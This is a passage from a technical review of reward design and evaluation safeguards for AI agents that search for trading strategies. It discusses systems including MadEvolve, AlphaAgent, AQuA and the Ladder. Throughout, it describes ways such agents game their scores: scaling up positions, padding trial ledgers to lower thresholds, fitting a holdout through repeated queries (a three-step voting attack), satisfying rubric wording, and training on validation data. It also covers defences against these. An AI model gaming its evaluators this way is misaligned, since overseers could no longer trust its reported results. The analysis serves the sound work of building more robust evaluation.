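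Here *r*ₜ is the strategy's return in period *t*, *f*ₜ is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods and Δ*t* is the length of each in years. The constant ρ sets how much the investor dislikes risk and usually lies between 2 and 4. Θ is an annual rate. A strategy with a Θ of 5% is as attractive to this investor as a riskless asset that pays 5% a year above the risk-free rate.

A larger gain always raises Θ, so an agent can't improve its score by capping gains. In the earlier example of four annual returns of 10%, 10%, 10% and 50%, cutting the last one to 20% raises the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 2.5 but lowers Θ, with ρ = 3, from 15.7% to 11.6%. A few tiny winning trades don't produce a high Θ either. Four gains of 0.1% in a year give a Sharpe ratio of about 2 but a Θ of only 0.4%.

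The sum inside the logarithm treats each period separately, so a bad start gives the agent no reason to take more risk later. For a strategy with normal returns and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the best volatility is about 0.6/ρ, or 20% when ρ is 3, regardless of earlier returns. Trading fairly priced options also has no expected benefit, provided ρ matches the risk aversion implied by market prices. ρ is usually set so that an uninformed investor does best by holding the benchmark.

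These properties concern expected scores, so they don't protect against a crash missing from the sample. The earlier strategy, which earns 0.5% in a normal month and has a 1.25% chance each month of losing 40%, has a true Θ of about −8% a year. Its estimated Θ would be about −24% in a three-year backtest with one crash, but about +6% in the 64% of three-year backtests with no crash.

The measure doesn't correct for selection either. Among 100 worthless strategies with 15% volatility and five years of data, the best would have an expected Θ of about 14%. Leaked information raises Θ as it does any other score. Out-of-date prices still raise it a little by lowering measured variance. Halving the measured variance of a strategy with 15% volatility adds about 1.7 percentage points.

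Using Θ as a reward also lets the agent exploit position size, which affects Θ but not the Sharpe ratio. An agent whose best strategy has a backtested Sharpe ratio of 2 would maximise Θ by borrowing until volatility reached 67%. If the true Sharpe ratio were 0.5, the true Θ at that size would be about −33% a year. An evaluator can prevent this by scaling every candidate to the same volatility before scoring. For strategies with normal returns, however, Θ then produces the same ranking as the Sharpe ratio, so its advantage is limited to strategies with non-normal returns.

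### MadEvolve's reward for profit

MadEvolve rewards profit in dollars after fees and estimated market impact, except when it evolves forecasts alone. Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected the Sharpe ratio because a strategy can inflate it by trading only on its most confident signals or sitting out noisy periods. They argue that the cost of market impact already discourages excessive risk, while the reward still favours strategies that earn money at scale.

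The obvious danger is that the agent simply trades more. In the simulator, the cost of a trade grows with its size to the power of 1.5. If every trade becomes *k* times as large, profit becomes

*kF* − *k*^1.5 × *I*,

where *F* is the original profit before impact and *I* is the original impact cost. The starting strategy had an *F* of about $99,000 and an *I* of about $16,000 on the 2024 data. Profit therefore peaks when trades are about 17 times as large, at roughly $550,000, compared with $83,000 at the original size. The penalty stops position sizes from growing forever, but only after the agent has had a chance to multiply the reward by more than six without a single new idea.

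A second restriction limits the number of tunable constants in each program, usually to 15–20. The program must declare them all at the top of its code, and exceeding the limit lowers its score. Kvasiuk and colleagues added the limit after pilot runs without it produced strategies that fitted the validation year well and failed afterwards. They also chose not to tune each candidate's constants automatically, because that would hide many extra trials inside each candidate. They don't report a controlled comparison with and without the limit, so its effect is unmeasured. Programs can still be complex in other ways. One winning program fed 79 features into its forecast, each with fitted weights.

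The starting strategy forecasts Bitcoin's price from three moving averages of recent returns, converts the forecast into a target position, and places one limit order a minute. Different runs evolved different parts of this strategy. The forecast was trained on data from 2022 and 2023, the reward was calculated on data from 2024, and the test period was January to October 2025.

| Part evolved | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Profit, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, test | Profit, test |
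|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.81 | $83,000 | 3.82 | $47,000 |
| Target position | 4.83 | $533,000 | 4.45 | $271,000 |
| Order placement | 6.49 | $2,238,000 | 5.12 | $1,205,000 |
| Both | 6.51 | $973,000 | 5.11 | $473,000 |
| Both, plus forecast features | 8.85 | $1,855,000 | 5.65 | $724,000 |

Much of the improvement lasted on the test data, where the evolved order placement earned nearly 26 times the baseline's profit, compared with 27 times in 2024. The run that evolved everything lost more of its advantage, falling from 22 times the baseline's profit to 15 times, and its win rate (the share of winning days or trades) fell from 69% to 50%. It still had the highest Sharpe ratio on the test data.

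Some of these gains come from trading more. In 2024, the evolved strategies traded 7 to 20 times as much as the baseline. Kvasiuk and colleagues used the formula above to calculate what the baseline would have earned at the same volume, and found that the evolved strategies earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount on the test data. This is a real improvement within the simulator, but much smaller than the headline multiples.

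A simpler loop shows how far a profit reward can favour size over quality. Kvasiuk and colleagues had Claude Code improve the same strategy over 200 rounds. Profit on the test data rose from $47,000 to $340,000, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 3.82 to 3.54. By the same formula, the baseline would have earned about $290,000 at that volume. The result also depended heavily on the prompt, and with a slightly different one, test profit rose by only 44%.

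### A better forecast that lost money

One MadEvolve run evolved only the forecast, using the composite of R², IC and ICIR. The result looked sound in the unseen test period, where the daily IC was 0.099, compared with 0.059 for the baseline, and R² doubled from 0.0017 to 0.0034.

Kvasiuk and colleagues then connected this forecast to the original trading rules. Profit in 2024 rose to 2.5 times the baseline, but on the test data it fell to 0.59 times the baseline ($28,000 instead of $47,000), and the maximum drawdown was six times as large. They blame the trading rules, which had been tuned to the original model's smaller forecasts. After they retuned eight settings on the 2024 data, the new forecast earned $160,000 on the test data, compared with $103,000 for the baseline retuned the same way.

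Poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the same untuned rules had worked very well with the new forecast in 2024. The retuned version's Sharpe ratio on the test data was 4.15, no better than the retuned baseline's, and its maximum drawdown was $88,000, compared with $17,000 for the baseline. It kept 22% of its 2024 profit, while the baseline kept 46%. The evolved forecast probably contains some signal, but rewarding accuracy gave little indication of how profitable or risky that signal would be to trade.

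### Does MadEvolve find signals or luck?

Kvasiuk and colleagues conclude that their loop does research rather than p-hacking, mainly because its gains persisted on unseen data. They also compare the final strategy with a "null model", a hypothetical search whose gains come only from luck.

In the null model, each round draws a profit at random from a normal distribution centred on the baseline's profit of $83,000, with a standard deviation of $17,000. The standard deviation is the baseline's profit divided by its Sharpe ratio. The best of *K* rounds should then earn about

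$83,000 + $17,000 × √(2 ln *K*).

With *K* = 335, this comes to about $141,000. The strategy that evolved everything made $1,855,000 in 2024, which is 103 standard deviations above the baseline.

The comparison is unfair because the imaginary search keeps the baseline's position sizes, while the evolved strategy traded 14.6 times as much. Enlarging the baseline's trades by that factor would have produced about $545,000, or 27 standard deviations above the baseline, without any discovery.

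Using Sharpe ratios removes most of the effect of size. The ceiling for the lucky search becomes 4.81 + 3.41, or about 8.2. The evolved strategy reached 8.85, which still beats the ceiling, but by less than one standard error. The null model is also based on 335 rounds, although the run tested 743 programs. This matters much less, since using 743 raises the ceiling only to about 8.4. Both ceilings assume independent trials, so the true ceiling for a search that builds on its own results may be lower.

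Kvasiuk and colleagues put the result 45 standard deviations above the baseline on the test data. The improvement in the Sharpe ratio from 3.82 to 5.65 is about 1.6 standard errors over 283 days, if the baseline's ratio is treated as known, as it is in the null model. All four runs in the table improved on the baseline's test ratio, which is encouraging, but they used the same ten months of prices, so they are not independent confirmations.

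Test profit also rose as the search went on, which Kvasiuk and colleagues count as evidence against p-hacking. This argument has the same weakness, because test profit rises if the search makes a profitable baseline's trades larger, even if nothing else improves. The original rules would have made about $380,000 of the final strategy's $724,000 if they had traded at the same volume.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though the evidence is much weaker than 103 standard deviations suggests. The larger problem is that the 2024 and 2025 results come from the same simulator. It fills a buy order completely, at its limit price, whenever the lowest price of the minute is below that limit, and it ignores other orders waiting at the same price. The price data also combine several exchanges, so the low may come from an exchange where the order was not placed. A strategy that exploits these features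 would show a profit in both years.

The largest profits came from evolving order placement, the part that depends most on how the simulator fills orders. That strategy earned about 0.022% of the amount it traded in 2024, so an average error of that size in the simulated fill prices would erase the profit. Kvasiuk and colleagues say that their results don't transfer directly to live trading. They also suspect that their forecasts were so accurate because of artificial patterns in the combined data. Running the final strategies on order-book data from a single exchange would test these assumptions better than running them on more years in the same simulator.

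### Rewards for novelty, simplicity and a matching hypothesis

Other designers reward features that they expect to go with real signals. Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, built a system in which one agent proposes a hypothesis about the market, a second turns it into a factor (a formula that scores stocks), and a third runs the backtest. A penalty discourages factors that are complicated, unoriginal or unrelated to the hypothesis:

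- For simplicity, the system counts the length of the formula, its free parameters and the number of different data series it uses.
- For originality, it writes each formula as a tree of operations and finds the largest branch shared with any formula in a library of known factors.
- For agreement with the hypothesis, a language model gives one score from 0 to 1 for how well the factor's description matches the hypothesis, and another for how well the formula matches the description.

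As printed, the formula penalises agreement, because it adds the agreement scores to a total that is supposed to be low. This is presumably a sign error.

Over four test years, AlphaAgent beat the benchmark by 11.0% a year among 500 Chinese stocks and by 8.7% a year among S&P 500 stocks, after trading fees. The information ratios, which divide these excess returns by their volatility, were 1.49 and 1.05. Each ratio has a standard error of about 0.5 over four years, before any correction for the search.

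To test the penalties, Tang and colleagues removed all three at once. The "hit ratio", their term for the proportion of factors with exceptional returns, fell from 29% to 16%. This supports the penalties as a package, but it can't show which ones helped or whether one did harm. The cut-off for an exceptional return is unclear, because Tang and colleagues describe it as the top 5% of all generated factors, which is hard to reconcile with hit ratios this high. In a separate test, they removed the library of ready-made operations from which the agent builds its formulas. The share of factors that ran without errors fell from 83% to 75%, but this measures whether the code works rather than whether the factors overfit.

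Each penalty also gives the agent something new to optimise. For example, an agent can make a formula look original by rewriting it. The expressions close/delay(close, 20) and log(close) − log(delay(close, 20)) both measure the price change over 20 days and rank stocks identically, yet the largest branch they share is delay(close, 20). Comparing their forecasts would reveal the duplication. A reward for originality may also steer the search away from the few patterns with solid evidence, although those are most likely to be crowded.

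Requiring simple formulas limits how closely each one can fit noise, but not how many the agent tries. Some indirect evidence suggests that simplicity helps. Kvasiuk and colleagues also had Claude Code evolve the Bitcoin forecast, with at most ten features and no pair correlated at 0.85 or more. After retuning, this forecast made $235,000 on the test data with a Sharpe ratio of 5.27, while MadEvolve's forecast, which had 77 features, made $160,000 with a ratio of 4.15. They think the limits may be part of the reason, but the two searches also differed in other ways.

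Agreement with a hypothesis is the easiest of the three checks to pass without a signal. AlphaAgent returns backtest results to the agent that writes the hypotheses, so from the second round on, a hypothesis can explain what has already worked. A language model can write a plausible story for almost any pattern. The check is still useful for finding coding mistakes, such as a factor meant to measure liquidity that contains no trading volume.

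### Rewards for good reasoning

If agents explain their decisions, a designer could reward the quality of the explanation instead of profit, which is noisy. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better explanations go with better results in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*. Their agents debated how to divide a portfolio among up to 35 US stocks, then held it for three months. A language model scored each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and claims about cause and effect.

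Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio (*p* = 0.29) and 0.03 with total return. The researchers also compared pairs of runs on the same stocks and quarter, which removes most of the market's influence. Within these pairs, changes in the reasoning score had a correlation of −0.02 with changes in the Sharpe ratio.

This is weaker evidence of no link than it appears. Nearly all the runs had similar reasoning scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 compared with 1.65 for their Sharpe ratios, so a real effect would be hard to see. The 210 runs also reused the same 35 market scenarios. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would run from about −0.06 to 0.21.

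The experiments with different prompts are more informative, because they changed the reasoning score much more. Detailed instructions about claims, evidence and causes raised it from 0.72 to 0.84. The average quarterly return hardly changed, at 4.1% compared with 4.2% for basic prompts. The portfolios did become less volatile, partly because the share held in cash rose from 8% to 17%. Huang and colleagues suggest that holding cash is easy to defend, even when it isn't the best investment. If so, rewarding an agent for its reasoning could teach it to make cautious choices because they are easy to defend.

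The instructions and the scoring rubric also used the same ideas about causal reasoning, so the higher score may partly reflect agents writing what the scorer looked for. In a related experiment, agents with weak causal arguments were asked to revise them. Their reasoning scores improved, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues note that trading on price patterns often has no clear causal explanation, so a rubric that requires one may penalise useful evidence. In ten of another 17 runs, they found coherent reasoning that didn't match the portfolio the agents chose, so a reward based on the text alone would have rewarded those runs too.

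Preserving disagreement worked better than improving arguments. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the system made them revise again with a limit on how much they could change. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (*p* = 0.028), but the effect nearly disappeared when a third agent joined, and milder instructions had no measurable effect. Huang and colleagues tried many variations, so one *p*-value like this is only suggestive. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) likewise reports that debate lowered the Sharpe ratio below that of the best single specialist. *The Price of Thought* (2026) found no material benefit from letting models reason for longer before choosing stocks, and 13 of its 18 portfolios lost money on average after costs.

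Optimising a reasoning score would probably further weaken its link to profit. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on rubrics learn to satisfy the wording of each criterion while the overall quality of their answers declines. It mentions randomly dropping some criteria in each training step as one remedy, so that the model is never scored on the same rubric twice. This makes the rubric harder to game, but it can't make a well-argued forecast more likely to be right. Using a reasoning score to find unsupported claims is safer than using it as a reward.

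### Deflated scores as rewards

A loop could also subtract the expected effect of luck from each score before using it as the reward. At any moment this deduction is the same for every candidate, so, as Gençay points out, it doesn't change which one ranks first. The deflated reward therefore steers the search in the same direction as a raw Sharpe ratio, and only affects which results the loop accepts and when it stops. It also fully rewards leaked information, as it did when Gençay's planted strategy received a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

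The agent can keep the threshold low by testing ideas without recording them, or by padding the ledger with mediocre near-copies, which is called variance dilution. After a few dozen trials, adding almost any candidate within about one standard deviation of the average lowers the threshold, so variance dilution can happen without any intention to cheat.

Gençay examined a reward system that could make the problem worse. The agent starts with 100 points, loses one for each trial, and gains 20 whenever a new best candidate clears the threshold. In principle, it could run mediocre trials to lower the threshold, collect the 20 points and use them to run more mediocre trials. In the earlier test that added 30 such trials to 12 recorded searches, a later candidate cleared the lowered threshold in four of them, compared with one when the threshold had a minimum variance or could never fall. The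 agent would have gained fewer points than it used on the 30 trials, but a larger reward could change that.

Preventing the threshold from falling creates a subtler incentive to avoid bold experiments. Once the agent has a qualifying candidate, an extreme score from a new experiment could permanently raise the threshold and disqualify that candidate at the final check. Minor variations are safer, so the reward discourages the exploration that a research agent is supposed to do.

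Using the theoretical sampling variance, as *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* does, leaves the trial count as almost the only thing the agent can influence. When that project's ledger grew from 545 to 1,620 trials, the threshold rose by only about 10%.

Even an honest count of trials depends on how a trial is defined. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* counted 14,580 trials by multiplying 2,916 possible settings by five random starts, and none of its performance gains survived the correction. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) could rerun only seven versions of its rule for selling stocks, so it estimated the spread of results from those, although earlier trials had also varied the rules for buying. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the number of independent trials from how similar their settings are, so an agent could lower the estimate by choosing similar settings. If these choices affect the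 reward, the designer should settle them before the search starts.

Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, argue that the deflated Sharpe ratio is the wrong tool for such a loop, because it assumes a fixed batch of trials. A learning agent reads each result before choosing the next trial and may never stop. Their alternative scores a factor only on market data that arrives after the agent submits it. Each factor starts with one unit of imaginary capital. Every day, the evaluator stakes a fraction *λ* of that capital on the factor ranking the day's returns correctly, and multiplies the capital by

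1 + *λX*,

where *X* is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks. With *λ* = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.04, the capital grows by 2%. If the factor has no predictive power, the capital can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. The threshold for admission rises with the number of factors submitted.

In simulations with known answers, this evaluator admitted no false factors, while three evaluators that imitated looser common practices admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 per submission. On ten years of Chinese stock data, it admitted about 12 factors per run that were too weak to be worth trading, compared with 37 to 78 for the looser evaluators when a language model made the proposals. The guarantee requires that the agent know nothing about the later data, which may not hold when a language model is tested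 on years covered in its training data.

The method is slow, since a genuine factor took about 500 trading days to be admitted. It also favours factors with the most reliable daily predictions, which passed fastest. In this study, those factors were bets on short-term price reversals, which were unprofitable after trading costs. As a result, the portfolio of admitted factors had a lower Sharpe ratio after costs than one with no admission test. Qu and colleagues found that waiting a fixed period and then testing once produced a better portfolio.

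## Sealing the evaluator and limiting what the agent learns from it

A locked evaluator stops an agent from tampering with its score, but the agent still learns something about the test data from every score it receives. With enough queries, it can fit that data without opening the file.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, describe an attack that does this. Suppose the holdout is one year of 250 trading days, and the evaluator reports how often a list of up-or-down forecasts was right. The attack has three steps:

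1. Submit 100 random lists of forecasts.
2. Keep the lists that were right on at least half of the days, which will be about 50 of them.
3. For each day, use the majority forecast of the lists kept.

Each of these lists is slightly better than chance on those days, and the vote adds up their advantages. The combined list is right on about 64% of the days but has no predictive value in any other year. If all daily price moves are the same size, its Sharpe ratio is about 4.6. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies would reach only about 2.5, so adjusting only for the number of trials underestimates the inflation when later trials use the answers to earlier ones.

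An analyst can also overfit a holdout without attacking it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on both sets but 50% accurate on fresh data. The same error occurs in a research loop that uses a holdout to select individual signals and then tests their combination on the same holdout.

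Dwork and colleagues also prove that if any fixed hypothesis has at most a probability *β* of passing a test by luck, a hypothesis chosen after *k* bits of feedback has a probability of at most 2ᵏ*β*. This is because *k* bits can take only 2ᵏ different values. Ten yes-or-no answers could therefore raise a chance of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. This is a worst case, but it explains why fewer and coarser answers make a holdout last longer.

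### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, the main algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, checks whether a result on the design data also holds on the holdout. For each query, such as how often a rule forecasts the right direction, it does the following:

1. Calculate the average on the design data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold *T*, with some random noise added, return the design-data average.
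3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise and reduce a budget *B* by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a rule is right on 54% of design days and 52% of holdout days, Thresholdout will usually return 54%, and the agent learns only that the two figures are close. If the rule is right on 60% of design days but 51% of holdout days, Thresholdout will return a figure near 51% and use up one unit of the budget. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 variables carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

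With probability 1 − *β*, all *m* answers given before the budget runs out are within *τ* of the truth if the number of holdout observations is on the order of

(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*²) × min(*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))).

The number of queries has only a logarithmic effect, so extra queries matter little unless they overfit. But most candidates in a trading search do overfit and would quickly exhaust the budget.

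The constants in the proof are a bigger problem. Under its conditions, answering 100 queries to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million observations, or more than 5,000 years of trading days, even with a budget of one. If the agent had fixed all 100 hypotheses in advance, about 415 observations would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their simulation.

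The proof also assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution and scores that are averages between 0 and 1, which a Sharpe ratio is not. For market data, Thresholdout is best seen as a sensible practice without a usable guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that covers a wider class of hypotheses and is meant for confirming findings before publication.

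### The Ladder

The Ladder reveals less. Blum and Hardt designed it for leaderboards, where participants only need to know the best score so far. It measures loss, so lower is better:

1. Calculate the candidate's loss on the holdout.
2. If it is lower than the best displayed loss by more than a step *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η* and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

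With a step of 0.02 and a starting best of 0.50, four submissions would produce these answers:

| Candidate's loss | Loss needed to change the display | Agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | below 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.475 | below 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.470 | below 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.455 | below 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Ladder gives no response to small lucky improvements, so the agent can't collect and combine them. With *n* holdout observations and *k* submissions, the gap between the displayed best score and the true best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting attack can create an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12% when *n* is 1,000. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

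The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for daily data. Guaranteeing an error below 20 percentage points for 100 submissions takes more than 4,000 observations, or about 16 years of daily data.

Blum and Hardt's practical version replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the candidate and the current best. In a test on 4,000 random labels, an adapted voting attack produced only a small bias. Applying the method to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition hardly changed the rankings.

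A trading version could compare daily returns in the same way. With four years of data, a candidate whose returns are uncorrelated with the current best would need a Sharpe ratio about 0.71 higher to beat it by one standard error. If the returns had a correlation of 0.9 and similar volatility, 0.22 would be enough. One standard error is a lenient threshold, since about one in six equally good candidates would pass it by luck.

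Running several agents weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents with separate Ladders can pool the answers they receive, so they should share one Ladder.

Coarse feedback may not slow the search much. On all eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), machine-learning research agents that were told only whether each attempt had improved did about as well as agents that saw full scores. But in a stress test that let agents use the validation data, they all discovered that training on it was the best way to raise the score. The Ladder would not prevent this, because it limits only what an agent learns from scores.

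### Restricted languages and AQuA

An agent that writes its own code can also use future data by accident. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AQuA* how this happened in an early version of their research system, where one agent wrote feature code and a second checked it for look-ahead.

The code for one feature divided the volume traded so far that day by the full day's total, which nobody knows until the close. If 4 million shares have traded by noon, the feature equals 0.8 if the day's total will be 5 million and 0.25 if it will be 16 million, so a low value at noon reveals a busy afternoon. The reviewing agent approved the feature because its description mentioned only past volume. The feature's information coefficient (IC) was far higher than that of similar features, but this advantage disappeared when the data was cleanly re-split. A manual audit then found the fault.

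Guo and colleagues responded by taking away the agents' ability to write feature code. The agents now build formulas from a fixed set of operators, for example

rank(corr(return, volume, 20)) − rank(std(return, 20)).

This gives a high score to assets whose returns and volumes have moved together over the last 20 days and whose returns have been steady. Operators that work across time read only a window ending at the current moment, and operators that compare assets read only current values. Any combination of them therefore avoids future data, so the agent can't write the faulty volume feature.

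AQuA contains two separate systems. One writes formulas called factors, and the other changes a prediction model's settings, such as its architecture or training method. Neither can edit the data splits, the labels or the evaluator.

The restriction covers the formulas but not the data they use, so a field with the wrong timestamp or a faulty operator would still leak future information. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that keeping the final test data out of the search depends on the discipline of the people running it, since someone with direct access could look at the data.

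The factor system reached a combined IC of about 0.190 on five-minute cryptocurrency data. The search selected its factors on the same validation data that produced this result, so selection has probably inflated it. The individual factors had ICs of around 0.03, and it would take about 40 uncorrelated factors like these to reach 0.190. Guo and colleagues say a separate test period is still needed.

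The system also requires each hypothesis to include a predicted direction, but the backtest then tests both directions and keeps the better one. This doubles the chance that a worthless factor passes a one-sided test. It also allows a factor to enter the archive even when the data contradict its hypothesis.

The evidence for the model system is stronger. It forecast US stock returns over the next 30 minutes, and was trained on data from 2010 to 2019 and tested on data from 2021 to 2025, with a gap in 2020. Its IC was 0.084, compared with 0.061 for the best standard model. A portfolio based on the forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 2.15 after assumed costs, or 2.50 after adjusting its size to recent volatility. When every choice used only earlier data, the ratio was about 2.0.

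Over five years, a ratio of 2.0 is more than four standard errors above zero, so luck in a single test is unlikely to explain it. The 2.0 figure is also more credible than 2.50, because Guo and colleagues describe only this version as free of hindsight. Their account of the test data is ambiguous. They say that the agent sees only validation scores, but also that the evaluator scores every run on "held-out" data and stores the result for later proposals. These statements agree only if "held-out" sometimes means the validation data.

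Guo and colleagues withhold the formulas, the exact features and the definition of the labels. They also don't report how many configurations the agent tried or how much the portfolio traded. They assumed a trading cost of only 0.02%. If the portfolio trades an amount equal to its capital each day, every additional 0.01% of cost reduces its annual return by 2.5 percentage points. Without knowing how much it traded, outsiders can't judge whether the portfolio would still be profitable at higher costs.

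### Zhang's Autonomous Quant Researcher

Zhang's Autonomous Quant Researcher combines a restricted language with a holdout that can be opened only once. The language model returns a small data file with a hypothesis and a rationale. In the options version, the hypothesis specifies an entry time, a condition such as the return since the market opened, and one of two option trades with capped losses. Trusted code interprets the file. An earlier version accepted Python programs, which needed a sandbox and could still do things the evaluator had not anticipated.

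Each campaign follows a fixed order:

1. Before the first result, the system freezes the data periods, costs, trial budget and gates. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
2. It refuses duplicates and proposals that change only one number in an earlier idea, and accepts at most two candidates from the same family. Refused proposals don't use up the trial budget.
3. After discovery, at most three candidates that passed every gate move on to validation. The statistical test becomes stricter as the shortlist grows.
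4. The program then stops. Opening the holdout takes a separate instruction, and the system first writes a permanent receipt, so even a crash uses up the holdout.

The gates require a profit after costs, a profit at higher costs and a minimum number of trades. In the reference version, no validation year may show a loss. Another gate recalculates the average profit 2,000 times from randomly redrawn weeks and requires the low end of the results to be positive. It redraws whole weeks because the same shock often affects trades in the same week. A ranking score is used to choose among candidates that pass, but a high score can't make up for a failed gate.

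Refusing near-duplicate rules also makes it harder for an agent to lower a deflated threshold by submitting mediocre copies, a weakness that Gençay found in trial ledgers. However, rules that are written differently can still make nearly the same trades.

Every proposal, refusal, crash and result goes into a ledger. Each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the record before it, so if someone changes or deletes a record, the next hash no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate all the hashes, so outsiders need their own copy of a recent one to detect this.

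### The campaign record

Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns. Some used a language model, while others ran through fixed lists of rules, so the record says more about the evaluator than about the model's ideas. These are some of the main results:

| Subject | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Selling same-day SPY options | 629 days, five variants, one repeat on QQQ | Profitable in some versions, but none met every condition |
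| Managing open option trades | 120 rules | None supported |
| Overnight S&P 500 options proposed by a model | 40 trials | None passed discovery |
| One-day S&P 500 options | 228 combinations | One passed validation, rejected as market drift |
| Daily rules for exchange-traded funds | 232 rules | Four passed discovery, none accepted |
| Hourly Bitcoin contracts | 138 hypotheses | One passed, using leaked information |
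| Large price gaps in single stocks | 1,945 events | Planned hypothesis failed, another pattern found |
| Share of trading away from exchanges | US stocks, 2021–2026 | Passed |

Zhang counts the last two as successes, but the first of them is less secure because the campaign set out to test whether price gaps continue and instead found that the day's losers recover after market-wide crashes. Data collected after that discovery would be a better test.

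The most informative failure came from the thirteenth run of a model's search for QQQ option trades. The rule from that run sold put spreads on Mondays and Tuesdays when the payment received exceeded 10% of the distance between the spread's two strike prices.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade, share of width | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
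| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule passed eight of nine holdout gates and remained profitable at doubled costs, but it lost money in one half of the period. Zhang rejected it. The holdout covered only six months, so the standard error of its Sharpe ratio was about 1.4, and the result doesn't rule out a true ratio of 2. The validation period was equally short. If any of the twelve earlier runs had used the same validation months, those months were no longer unseen data when this rule passed validation.

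The campaign's frozen specification was missing when Zhang wanted to open the holdout, because the system had saved it in a temporary folder. Zhang rebuilt it and confirmed that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. The system now stores the specification with the ledger.

### Failures that passed the gates

Zhang also lists misleading results that the original gates let through, and the change that followed each one.

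| What passed | Why it was misleading | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight option trade with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation | 56% of the profit came from the market's own movement | Test the profit that remains after removing that movement |
| Buying funds after a 20-day rise, and also after a 20-day fall | The funds rose during discovery | Read each condition together with its opposite |
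| An overnight strategy that Zhang promoted to the holdout | Its cost estimate came from a single night | Report the break-even cost and measure costs before opening a holdout |
| A Bitcoin rule based on trading volume | The volume came from the period it predicted | Treat such conditions as description, not evidence |

The drift test works like the calculation of alpha, so it catches strategies that simply own a rising market. It doesn't catch the hidden crash risk of selling options, because that risk doesn't move in proportion to the market.

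Rejecting a condition whenever its opposite also passes can discard a real pattern. For example, returns might be higher after both large rises and large falls than after quiet periods. Comparing each rule with buying on random days would distinguish this pattern from ordinary market drift.

The Bitcoin leak shows why even a restricted set of rules needs correct dates for every input. Each of these four changes followed a particular failure, so there is little reason to think the list is complete.

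### An audit that changes the next search

Zhang revised the gates by hand between campaigns. *EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar process with two loops. In the inner loop, a language model suggests building blocks and a genetic algorithm combines and mutates them into formulas. Each formula's score is its worst result across several stretches of development data, minus a penalty for complexity. The outer loop audits the whole cycle after it ends and changes the rules for the next one.

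The first stage of the audit checks for signs of overfitting, such as results that depend on a few dates or on the random starting point. It also repeats the search on shuffled data with the same number of trials. If *b* of *R* shuffled searches match or beat the real winner, the estimated probability of such a result by luck is

(1 + *b*)/(*R* + 1).

With 99 shuffled searches, of which four match the winner, this gives 5%. If each shuffled search adapts to its own results as the real one does, the test avoids having to count independent trials, but it requires many extra searches.

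In the second stage, the system proposes changes to the part of the process that seems responsible for a failure. The changes apply only to the next cycle, and the system can't rescore completed work. In one cryptocurrency run, the audit rejected all 240 candidates from the fifth cycle and banned 15 building blocks. The next cycle produced three approved factors. Yang and colleagues caution that this sequence doesn't prove the audit caused the improvement.

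Removing the outer loop reduced the annualised information ratio on unseen cryptocurrency data from 3.71 to 0.75. Stopping after the first cycle gave 1.57, so continuing without an audit appeared to make performance worse. But the test lasted only ten weeks, which makes the standard error of each ratio about 2.3, and Yang and colleagues report one result per version.

The audit also left the development scores heavily inflated. The best factor's ratio fell from 7.7 in development to 4.1 in testing for cryptocurrencies, from 2.5 to 1.0 for Chinese stocks and from 5.2 to 2.5 for US stocks. Only one of the four rival systems also stayed positive in all three markets. The stock tests lasted about three and a half months each.

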